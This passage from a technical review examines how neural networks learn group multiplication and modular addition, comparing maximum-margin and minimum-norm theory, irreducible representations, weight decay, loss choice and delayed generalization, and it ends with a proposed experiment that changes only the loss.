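Their appendix covers part of this case, giving linear equations for a chosen set of irreps and an equal number of conjugacy classes. If the solutions satisfy certain inequalities, a maximum-margin network can be built from the chosen irreps alone, and only the chosen classes need to lie on the margin. The appendix doesn't include a worked example.

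S6 is the smallest symmetric group that fails the condition. Its sum is about +10.3 at permutations that combine a four-cycle with a transposition. But S6 has 720 elements, and the theorem's construction would need over 16,000 neurons, so a smaller group is easier to analyze and test.

One such group is S3 × S3 × S3. Its 216 elements are triples of permutations, multiplied position by position. Each irrep corresponds to a choice of one S3 irrep for each position, which gives 27 irreps, 26 of them nontrivial. Dimensions and characters multiply across the positions, so the sum in the condition, with the trivial irrep included, is a product of three factors, one for each position. Each factor is 7.66 if the permutation in that position is the identity, 0 if it is a transposition and −0.83 if it is a three-cycle.

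For the class (three-cycle, three-cycle, identity), the product is (−0.83)² × 7.66, or 5.25. Subtracting the trivial irrep's contribution of 1 leaves about +4.25, so the condition fails. It also fails when the identity is in the first or second position and the other two are three-cycles, but it holds for every other class. With only two copies of S3, the condition holds for every class, because the corresponding sum for two three-cycles is −0.31.

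Solving the margin problem for three copies gives the comparison below. Each strength is the coefficient of χ(abc⁻¹) in the logits, multiplied by 216, after both networks are scaled to a margin of 1.

| Positions with the standard irrep | Number of nontrivial irreps | Dimension | Strength in the exact fit | Strength in a maximum-margin network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
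| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The maximum-margin network uses none of the seven one-dimensional irreps. Its logits for 203 of the 215 wrong answers are exactly 1 below the logit for the right answer. The logits for the other 12 wrong answers, which belong to the classes that fail the condition, are lower by another 1/12. An exact fit would have to raise those 12 logits to the level of the other 203, which increases the norm.

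Other networks can reach the same margin with a different balance among the larger irreps, but none uses a one-dimensional irrep. Under the weights used to prove the optimum, a one-dimensional neuron has 39% of the best neuron's margin.

With a weak L2,3 penalty and a complete table, cross-entropy should therefore eliminate the one-dimensional irreps, while squared loss should keep them. No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction. Morwani and colleagues trained on three groups that all meet the condition, but they used cross-entropy in every run.

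The margin would be a poor measure for such a test, because the best margin is only 1% larger than that of the exact fit. The irreps and the shape of the logits would show the difference more clearly. In the maximum-margin network above, the best multiple of the centered target leaves 7.3% of the variation in the logits unexplained, while in an exact fit it leaves none.

The network would also have to be wide. On average, the seven irreps together account for only about 3% of the power in a random weight vector, so a narrow network might lack them by chance. Training networks with both losses from the same starting weights would help separate the effect of the loss from chance differences in initialization.

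### Fixed weight decay with irreps of different sizes

On the addition table, the strength of an L2,3 penalty affects only the scale of the best network. This is not true for groups whose irreps differ in dimension, even S3, where the margin theorem applies.

Under squared loss with centered targets, the error has a separate term for each irrep. Balancing that term against the penalty gives the strength

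λ = d/|G| − μ d^1.5,

where μ is proportional to the penalty, and the irrep disappears if this is negative. Penalties shrink large irreps by a greater percentage than small ones, and a strong enough penalty removes the largest irreps first. A very weak penalty removes none.

Cross-entropy behaves differently because its gradient weights each wrong answer by its softmax probability. For every irrep to remain in the best network, these probabilities must be proportional to the weights in the margin proof. In S3, this means a wrong answer that differs from the right one by a three-cycle must be 1.83 times as probable as one that differs by a transposition. Its logit is therefore higher by log 1.83, or 0.60, however large the other differences between logits become. As the penalty vanishes, this gap becomes negligible relative to the margin, so the wrong logits divided by the margin become equal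 in the limit.

For S3 × S3 × S3, some of the required weights are negative, but softmax probabilities are always positive. The best network under cross-entropy must therefore leave out at least one nontrivial irrep at every penalty strength, so the predicted difference between the losses doesn't depend on taking the penalty to zero.

These calculations describe global minima under the L2,3 norm. They don't cover ordinary weight decay, which already favors fewer frequencies in modular addition, and they don't show which irreps a network learns during training.

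### How neurons settle on an irrep

In their June 2026 paper on group composition, He and colleagues prove that neurons can each converge to a single irrep while the outputs are still small. The proof applies to the first stage of their training procedure, in which each neuron's scale is fixed. It uses the first-order approximation to cross-entropy, so its conclusion also holds for squared loss with centered targets. It covers every finite group, including those with complex irreps, and requires no condition on the characters.

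For random starting weights, with probability one, each neuron converges to a single nontrivial irrep together with its complex conjugate, if that is a different irrep. All its other coefficients vanish. Within the surviving irrep, the three coefficient matrices û, v̂ and ŵ each have rank one, and each is a positive multiple of a product of the other two:

ŵ ∝ v̂û, û ∝ v̂*ŵ, v̂ ∝ ŵû*,

where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. In modular addition, the coefficients are single numbers, and all three relations reduce to the familiar rule that the output phase is the sum of the input phases.

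For the standard irrep of S3, a rank-one matrix means that the neuron's weight for element g is found by applying the symmetry g to a fixed arrow in the plane and measuring the result along another fixed direction. A general neuron for this irrep could add two such measurements, but training leaves only one.

As in modular addition, gradient flow concentrates a neuron's power because this raises its energy, the group version of the alignment functional. The proof classifies all the points where the flow could stop. If a point with positive energy still has two irreps or a higher-rank matrix, shifting some weight between the parts increases the energy, so the point is unstable. Other unwanted endpoints are also unstable or can be reached only from exceptional starting weights. Random initialization avoids all these unwanted endpoints with probability one.

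The margin proof by Morwani and colleagues also requires rank-one matrices, though their theorem statement omits this. Their bound on a neuron's margin holds with equality only if the coefficient matrices have rank one and are aligned with each other. The neurons that the early dynamics produce therefore have the same internal form as those in a maximum-margin network, although their irreps can differ.

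He and colleagues tested the theorem on a group with 21 elements. It has two generators, x and y, with x⁷ = y³ = 1 and yxy⁻¹ = x². They chose it because, unlike S3, it has irreps whose complex conjugates are different irreps. It has three irreps of dimension one and two of dimension three.

After training, each of the 20 neurons shown had almost all its power in one irrep and its conjugate. The matrices also came to satisfy the proportionality relations, and the ratio of their second-largest singular value to their largest fell towards zero, as expected for rank-one matrices. The network learned the whole table, but for non-commutative groups perfect accuracy remains an experimental result, because the theorem describes individual neurons and does not prove that together they give the right answer.

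### Why larger irreps win more neurons

A neuron's maximum energy with a real irrep of dimension d is proportional to 1/√d. In S4, the maximum for a three-dimensional irrep is only 58% of the maximum for the one-dimensional sign irrep. If every neuron reached its highest possible energy, they would all carry the sign irrep, and the network could only distinguish even permutations from odd ones.

In experiments on S4, He and colleagues found that more neurons learned the larger irreps, which they attribute to the starting weights. A d-dimensional irrep has d² coefficients, so on average it receives d²/|G| of a random weight vector's power. In S4 this is 37.5% for each three-dimensional irrep and about 4% for the sign. Training amplifies these initial advantages, and the irrep that comes to dominate a neuron is stable even if another could have reached a higher energy.

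This explanation is well supported but incomplete. For commutative groups whose only self-conjugate irrep is the trivial one, He and colleagues prove that each nontrivial irrep is equally likely to win. They also prove that the irrep with the largest starting coefficient wins in a simplified case where the phases are aligned and the input and output magnitudes match. No theorem yet gives the odds for non-commutative groups, and He and colleagues list the final distribution of neurons as an open problem.

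Initialization therefore gives the network a range of irreps before any global criterion could select among them. It should also produce some one-dimensional neurons in a wide network trained on S3 × S3 × S3 under either loss. If cross-entropy removes the one-dimensional irreps, it must do so later, when the logits are large enough for the losses to differ.

### Learning irreps in sequence under squared loss

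Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, study the longer task of multiplying k group elements in order. They use squared loss and two-layer networks that sum the weighted inputs and apply a polynomial of degree k. When k = 2 and the polynomial is a pure square, this is the quadratic network. Each element's code is a rearrangement of one fixed list x, which need not be one-hot and is chosen so that different irreps can have different strengths.

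The analysis extends alternating gradient flow, the two-step description of training from tiny weights, to general groups. Among the irreps that the network has not yet learned, the highest utility belongs to the one with the largest value of

‖x̂‖^(k+1) / (C d)^((k−1)/2).

Here ‖x̂‖ is the largest singular value of the code's coefficient matrix for that irrep, and C is 1 for a real irrep and 2 for a complex one. With one-hot codes, ‖x̂‖ is 1 for every irrep, so only the denominator matters. For S3, the standard irrep's highest utility is 71% of the sign irrep's when k = 2 and 25% when k = 5. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that the weak preference for the smaller irrep at k = 2 explains why Chughtai and colleagues had trouble finding a clear order from small irreps to large ones.

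The preference for small irreps need not conflict with the S4 experiments, because the two results measure different things. The formula gives the irrep with the highest attainable utility, which should be learned first when training starts from vanishingly small weights. He and colleagues counted how many neurons settled on each irrep when all neurons had the same fixed scale. A few neurons could therefore learn a small irrep early while most settle on larger ones. At k = 2, differences in starting weights could easily outweigh a 29% disadvantage in utility.

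Once enough neurons for an irrep have become active, their best combined output equals that irrep's part of the target. The network then learns the next irrep, and after the last one its output fits the target exactly. Learning each irrep lowers the loss by that irrep's share of the target's squared length. For centered one-hot targets, this share is d²/(|G|−1), which is 80% for the standard irrep of S3 and 20% for the sign irrep.

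In this way, a network trained with squared loss and no weight decay could learn all the irreps that an exact fit needs. This assumes that neurons stay with their irrep while they reduce the loss. Marchetti and colleagues prove that the part of the loss from the product of all k inputs does not push neurons away from their irrep, but the remaining terms might. In their experiments, neurons stayed closer to one irrep when the starting weights were smaller.

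The theorem also requires codes that average to zero and give each irrep a different utility. Ordinary one-hot codes generally fail both requirements, because their entries sum to 1 and irreps of equal dimension can have the same utility. The predicted staircase is therefore less certain for the standard task, although the experiments with k = 2 showed it for suitable codes on both commutative and non-commutative groups.

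Longer sequences also make two-layer networks impractical. With pure kth powers, a network needs at least 2^(k−1) neurons to isolate one product of k inputs, which is the number Li and colleagues used. Marchetti and colleagues show that a recurrent network can avoid this growth by multiplying one new element at a time. They construct the weights for such a network but don't prove that training finds them.

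### Fourier weights from invariance alone

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) derives Fourier weights without using margins, norms or training dynamics. It considers models whose output stays the same when a group acts on the input, such as an image classifier that gives the same answer when a picture is rotated.

The simplest case is a neuron with complex weights W that responds to a list x of p numbers with |Σ W(g)x(g)|². Suppose shifting the list cyclically by one place never changes the response. Shifting the list has the same effect as shifting the weights in the opposite direction. Two sets of weights give the same response to every list only if they differ by a complex factor of size one, so W(g+1) = ζW(g) for some such factor ζ. After p shifts the weights return to where they started, so ζ^p = 1 and the weights form a single complex wave.

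The general theorem replaces ζ with a unitary matrix, the matrix counterpart of a complex number of size one, and the wave with an irrep. It assumes that the model has what the paper calls unitary symmetries, meaning that if two sets of weights have equal norms in each unit and compute the same function, each unit's weights differ only by a unitary matrix. Each unit must also be able to produce every output matrix of its size. Under these assumptions, each unit's weights are an irrep multiplied by a fixed matrix. To obtain every irrep and hence the full Fourier transform, the weights must also be orthogonal and have equal norms.

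In the experiments, models were trained to give the same output for an input and its transformed copy, with a penalty that favored orthogonal weights. For several groups, including S3, the complete multiplication table could be recovered from the learned weights. The models learned the symmetry from data, but the training objective explicitly rewarded invariance.

Group multiplication has a different kind of symmetry, in which the inputs and the answer labels shift together. In modular addition, adding 1 to a changes the correct answer, so the network's scores should stay the same only if the labels shift too. An exact fit has this joint symmetry, but its weights need not be waves, as in the memorizing network of Morwani and colleagues.

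The theorem does not apply to the memorizing network because the quadratic network lacks unitary symmetries. Shifting the inputs and the answer labels together turns each memorizing neuron into the one that stores another entry of the table. The network still computes the same function, even though every neuron's weights change by more than a scalar factor. For deep networks with complex first-layer weights, the theorem excludes such exchanges of neurons by requiring those weights to be orthogonal and the later layers to respond differently to each first-layer neuron near zero.

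The symmetry of the final function explains the form of the alignment functional, in which different irreps separate, but it cannot explain why training a quadratic network produces waves rather than neurons that memorize. The preference for neurons with a large value of that functional must come from the training dynamics or from a limit on the weights.

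## Whether features form before or after the training data are fitted

Experiments have found that the waves can form before or after a network fits its training pairs, depending largely on the size of the starting weights and how much of the table is used for training. Margin maximization late in training cannot have created waves that existed before the margins became large. If the waves appear only after fitting, the gradient that both losses share near zero output cannot explain them, because the outputs are no longer near zero.

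Fitting the training data can mean classifying every pair correctly or matching the targets exactly. Under squared loss, a network whose logits are a tenth of the centered target on every training pair classifies every pair correctly, yet 81% of its starting loss remains. An exact fit comes much later. Once the squared loss is exactly zero, its gradient is also zero, and without weight decay the weights stop changing. Any waves that appear after training accuracy reaches 100% must then form while some error remains. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so in exact arithmetic its gradient never vanishes on correctly classified data.

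### Small starting weights and the complete table

In He and colleagues' modular-addition experiments with small starting weights and training on the complete table, the frequencies compete within each neuron while the softmax is still close to uniform. For p = 23, the mean cross-entropy starts near log 23, or 3.14. Lyu and Li's margin theorem requires the mean over the 529 pairs to fall below 0.0013. The loss cannot fall that far until the waves have grown, and they grew steeply only after their phases had aligned.

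The order is similar under squared loss. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows*, a neuron turns towards its frequency while still too small to affect the output, and the loss drops afterwards.

In this setting, margin growth therefore does not initially produce the waves under either loss. It can still refine them later, for example by evening out the logits for wrong answers or changing how much weight each frequency gets.

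### Large starting weights and part of the table

With large starting weights, a network can fit its training pairs while its features barely change. Lyu and colleagues calculate how long this lasts. Suppose the weights start at α times fixed reference weights, chosen so that the initial output is zero. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks them to about r = α exp(−λt) times the reference by time t. In a network of order L, a small change in the weights' direction changes the output in proportion to r^L. For the quadratic network L is 3, so at r = 10 the weights need to turn only a thousandth as far as at r = 1 to produce the same change in output.

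While r is large, the network therefore behaves like a linear model on its random starting features, which is called the kernel regime or lazy training. The regime ends when r falls to about 1, at time

t ≈ (1/λ) log α.

Raising α from 10 to 100 doubles this delay, and cutting λ to a tenth makes it ten times longer. Lyu and colleagues prove that the switch from the linear-model solution to a KKT point of the margin problem becomes sharp as α grows. For squared loss, the switch is to a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem instead.

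They also trained ReLU networks on 40% of the table for p = 97, using cross-entropy, plain gradient descent and a weight decay of 0.0001. The networks fit every training pair within a million steps, but held-out accuracy stayed near chance for about ten times as long. At their step size of 0.002, weight decay alone takes five million steps to shrink the weights by a factor of e, so the delay is on the scale the theory predicts. Larger starting weights delayed the jump in held-out accuracy. Without weight decay, the network still eventually generalized, but gradually.

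The shrinking of the weights starts the change in features under both cross-entropy and squared loss. Under cross-entropy, the features change while the network approaches a solution of the margin problem, and this timing is the best argument that late margin maximization forms them. But a squared-loss network leaves its starting features at the same time and moves toward an exact fit with small weights instead. Whether the loss has an exponential tail determines which problem the network goes on to solve.

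### Why fixed features do not generalize

Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a network cannot learn modular addition from a small part of the data while it stays in the kernel regime. They use the fact that one-hot inputs carry no information about the order of the numbers, so shuffling the labels of the numbers, separately for a, b and c in a + b = c (mod p), produces a new task exactly as hard for the method as the original. A kernel method fixes its measure of similarity before using any answers, so it would have to do well on all the shuffled addition tables at once. With n training examples, its predictions are combinations of only n functions, which is too few to approximate so many tables.

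For squared loss, each triple (a, b, c) is one example, so there are p³ examples. Unless the method is trained on at least a constant fraction of them, its expected error is at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero. A similar limit has been proved for classification with cross-entropy, where the examples are the p² pairs.

The obstacle is the fixed features, not this symmetry alone, since gradient descent on the full network also treats all shuffled tables alike and can still learn. A network trained on a small part of the table must therefore change its features before it can generalize, whichever loss it uses.

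Mohamadi and colleagues also show sufficient conditions for generalization after the features have changed. These results use the ℓ∞ norm to measure the size of the weights.

| Loss | Sufficient condition | Share of the examples needed, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | Exact fit with nearly the smallest ℓ∞ norm | 1/p |
| Cross-entropy | Large margin relative to the ℓ∞ norm | 1/p^(1/3) |

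Under cross-entropy, these bounds use the margin to guarantee accuracy on held-out pairs. They do not imply that the weights must be waves or that a growing margin produces the features.

Experiments in the same study link the delay to the size of the starting weights. Mohamadi and colleagues tracked the network's kernel, which measures how similarly the network's outputs on two inputs respond to a small change in the weights. With cross-entropy, the kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training pairs, then changed a great deal. Under both losses, smaller starting weights narrowed the gap between training and held-out accuracy until it disappeared. Features can thus form before or after the network fits its training data, even with the same task and loss.

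### Waves at the moment of fitting

Ordinary starting weights lie between these extremes, and a network can hold a usable set of waves while its held-out accuracy is zero. Swaroop saved a copy of each ReLU network trained with cross-entropy when its training accuracy first reached 99%. Held-out accuracy was still zero at that point. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights with perfect waves, square for the inputs and cosine for the outputs, using the neuron's strongest frequency and its phases. The rebuilt networks had about 85% held-out accuracy. Applying the same procedure to random weights gave chance accuracy, about 1%.

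The rebuilt networks were much less accurate when they kept the learned amplitudes and biases. The frequencies and phases had therefore largely formed, but the relative amplitudes had not. In three runs with quadratic neurons, the rebuilt networks were perfectly accurate, though a network that fits its training pairs slowly may already generalize by the time it has fitted them.

This is strong evidence that late margin growth did not produce these phases. Some training pairs were still misclassified, so Lyu and Li's guarantee did not yet apply. Margin growth could still have helped the waves become cleaner and more equal in size afterward.

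He and colleagues saw a similar sequence for p = 23, training on 75% of the table with a weight decay of 2. While the network memorized, all the frequencies in a neuron grew, at different speeds. This produced a rough version of the Fourier solution that fitted the training pairs but failed on new ones. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies, and held-out accuracy rose. The total weight norm kept growing through the first part of this improvement, until about step 10,000, so weight decay can remove individual frequencies and accuracy can start to rise before the total norm falls.

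### Late features without weight decay

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, using squared loss, which lacks cross-entropy's exponential tail. The network fitted the training data first and generalized later, and its weight norm rose throughout training.

To control the delay, they multiplied the network's output by a constant. A large constant, like large starting weights, lets the network fit the data with tiny changes to its weights. Increasing the constant lengthened the delay, and reducing it removed the delay. Reducing it also removed the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

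The mechanism appears in a simpler regression problem, where the target is half the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. The number of examples needed to learn this target grows like D² for a network that keeps its random starting features, because those features are spread over every product of two inputs. It grows only like D if the network turns its weights towards the hidden combination. Kumar and colleagues found that, with a training set between those two sizes, the network first fits the data imperfectly with its starting features, then finds the hidden combination as it reduces the remaining error.

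Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, delayed generalization cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Experiments by Kumar and colleagues and by Gromov are counterexamples. These results are easier to reconcile with the theory if low training error is distinguished from an exact fit. The theory describes a network after it has converged to an exact fit, when only weight decay can change it. The networks in the counterexamples had not converged, and their small remaining error was still changing their features.

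These runs show that late generalization requires neither a loss with an exponential tail nor a falling weight norm. A rising normalized margin could still be necessary, because it can also accompany feature learning under squared loss.

### Shrinking weights at zero loss

Weight decay can keep a model learning after it fits the training data exactly. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates this with a model that has two weights and one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its weights start at (−1, 1). Training first moves them to about (0, 2), which fits the example but fails on other sums. Weight decay then moves them along the line of exact fits to about (1, 1), the smallest weights that fit the example, and the model adds any two numbers correctly.

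Musat proves a result close to that of Boursier and colleagues, showing that smooth networks trained with squared loss and very small weight decay drift in the same way. Near the set of weights that fit the training data exactly, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to the set, so only weight decay moves the weights along it.

To test whether this is enough to produce waves, Musat simulated the norm reduction alone for p = 37. At each step, the simulation set the output weights to the smallest ones that fitted the training pairs exactly, then moved the input weights to reduce the total squared norm. It used 512 ReLU neurons and 70% of the 703 unordered pairs. The training loss was exactly zero throughout, while held-out accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000.

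The input weights also developed the Fourier structure. At each frequency, the cosine and sine parts became equal in size and perpendicular to each other, so the numbers lay on a circle. Different groups of neurons came to represent different frequencies.

Norm reduction can therefore create Fourier features while the training error is zero and the raw margin is not growing. The simulation recomputes the output weights at every step and needs more neurons than training pairs, so it does not show that ordinary training works this way. In separate runs with ordinary training, though, the weight updates matched the norm-reducing direction most closely while held-out accuracy was rising. None of this work covers cross-entropy.

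The choice of norm matters as much as reducing it. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) proves that, among solutions that fit the training data exactly, the one with the smallest norm either recovers the true signal or has only trivial accuracy, depending on which norm is used.

Lyu and colleagues built an example in which the late stage of training lowers test accuracy. Their linear classifier first approached the widest margin under the Euclidean norm and later under the sum of absolute values. On data suited to the Euclidean norm, test accuracy reached 100% and then fell to nearly 50%. A late bias toward wide margins or small norms helps only if the norm suits the task. Modular addition suits the L2,3 norm, under which the widest-margin networks consist of waves.

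### Growing logits and rounding errors

With cross-entropy, the logit growth that Prieto and colleagues observed after fitting can eventually prevent the network from learning any further. Squared loss does not have this practical problem.

This happens because computers round sums to a limited number of digits. After rescaling, the right answer contributes 1 to the sum that the softmax divides by, and each wrong answer contributes exp(−gap), where the gap is how far its logit trails the right answer's. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything below about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves it unchanged, so once the right answer leads by about 16, the wrong answers no longer affect the sum. The computed loss and the gradient on the right answer's logit are then exactly zero. In 64-bit arithmetic, this happens at a lead of about 36.

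Prieto and colleagues saw the effect in networks trained without weight decay on addition modulo 113. With enough training pairs, held-out accuracy began to rise, then stopped when rounding errors set in. It rose higher in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. With fewer training pairs, the networks overfitted sooner, and the errors stopped learning before held-out accuracy began to rise.

This helps explain why weight decay matters more for cross-entropy. Weight decay limits the logits, which keeps the gradient from vanishing before the features can change. Under squared loss with ordinary targets, the correct answer's margin settles at 1, far below the point where rounding interferes. Rounding errors may also partly explain why Doshi and colleagues needed much more regularization with cross-entropy, although they did not test for them.

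Prieto and colleagues also replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, equal to x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With this change, which they call StableMax, the networks generalized without regularization while their weight norm rose substantially.

StableMax also changes the tail of the loss, which makes the result more informative about margins. Suppose the right logit is large and positive and the wrong ones are large and negative. Doubling all of them cuts the StableMax loss to about a quarter, but squares the small cross-entropy loss, for example from 0.001 to roughly 0.000001. StableMax therefore has a polynomial tail by definition, so the maximum-margin theorems do not apply to it. Delayed generalization in a classifier thus needs neither weight decay nor an exponential tail.

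The second change removes the logit growth by using an altered optimizer, ⊥Grad, which discards the part of the gradient that only scales the logits. Networks trained with it generalized quickly, without a long period of overfitting. Logit growth therefore does not produce generalization, and in these networks it delays it.

This does not rule out the normalized margin as a cause. In a homogeneous network, the optimizer keeps only the rotation of the weights, which is the part of their motion that raises the smoothed normalized margin of Lyu and Li. A network can increase its margin this way while its logits are still modest.

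### Changing features at a nearly constant loss

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan separate learning from growing confidence more directly. In the 20 runs described earlier, held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90% between updates 4,500 and 12,000, while cross-entropy stayed nearly constant. They chose this interval before drawing the starting weights and training pairs.

The loss stayed near 1.5. If all the wrong answers had equal logits, the right answer would have a margin of about 2.2 and a probability of 22%. At that level, a pair with twice the margin still contributes 37% as much to the gradient as a typical pair. The pairs with the smallest margins are therefore far from dominating the gradient, which is a condition of the maximum-margin theorems.

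The features improved before the network used them. At regular intervals, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a fresh set of output weights to the training pairs by ridge regression, which is squared loss with a norm penalty. They used these weights only for measurement. The refitted version first reached 90% held-out accuracy at update 6,500 in every run, while the network with its own output weights reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

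A second theorem shows that this can happen even when the loss is low. For large primes and a random 80% of the table, the proof constructs starting weights from which the cross-entropy stays within 5% of a chosen level, however close to zero that level is. The refitted output weights are accurate from the first update, but the network's own output weights become accurate only at the end.

In all ten runs for both p = 89 and p = 113, the training cross-entropy of one-block transformers rose as held-out accuracy approached 100%. The networks became less confident on their training pairs as they learned the rule.

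Overall growth in confidence therefore cannot have caused the improvement in these runs. A rising normalized margin could have caused it, because the smallest margin and the weight norm can change while the average loss stays constant. The training method also limits how widely the result applies, because its fixed-length updates keep the weights moving on a loss plateau. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained deeper networks with fixed-length steps in the ordinary gradient direction, the networks still generalized, but the loss kept falling as they did so.

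### An experiment that changes only the loss

These studies differ in architecture, optimizer, starting weights and weight decay as well as in loss. A direct test would train the same quadratic network, from the same weights and on the same pairs, under three losses that have the same gradient at zero output:

- cross-entropy, with its exponential tail;
- the StableMax version, with a polynomial tail;
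- squared loss with a finite target.

Softmax cross-entropy and StableMax cross-entropy have the same gradient at the start because the StableMax function and the exponential have the same slope at zero. For squared loss, multiplying the centered target by 10 and dividing half the squared loss by 10 leaves the starting gradient unchanged and lets the margin reach 10 instead of 1, so the networks can be compared at similar margins.

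A suitable experiment would use p = 97, 512 neurons, plain gradient descent and 64-bit arithmetic, with some runs trained on half the table and others on the complete table. Each loss would need runs from small and large starting weights, with and without weak weight decay. Starting the output weights at zero keeps the initial logits at zero even when the input weights are large.

The proposed causes predict different results, which one could check by recording each neuron's share of power at its strongest frequency, its phase misalignment, the smallest and average margins, and the weight norm during training. Training progresses at different speeds under different losses, so the runs should be compared at the same events, such as the first time the network gets every training pair right, rather than at the same step.

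| Main cause of the waves | When they form | Pattern across the three losses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared early gradient | Before every training pair is correct | Most neurons take the same frequency under all three |
| Exponential tail | Afterwards, as the smallest margins take over the gradient | Clear waves only under cross-entropy |
| Norm reduction | Afterwards, at a time set by weight decay | Waves under all three with decay, and none without it |

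If the margin rises together with the waves, that would not show what causes the waves, because on the complete table the margin tends to rise whenever waves form, regardless of the cause.

The test therefore needs an intervention partway through training. One would copy the network when it first gets every training pair right, then train one copy under each of the three losses, with the squared-loss target matched to the current size of the logits. Another copy would train under cross-entropy with its weight norm held constant. If the waves sharpen equally in all the copies, neither the exponential tail nor the growth of the weights is responsible. If they sharpen only under cross-entropy, and only when the norm can grow, then late margin maximization shapes the features at that stage, even if an earlier process chose their frequencies.
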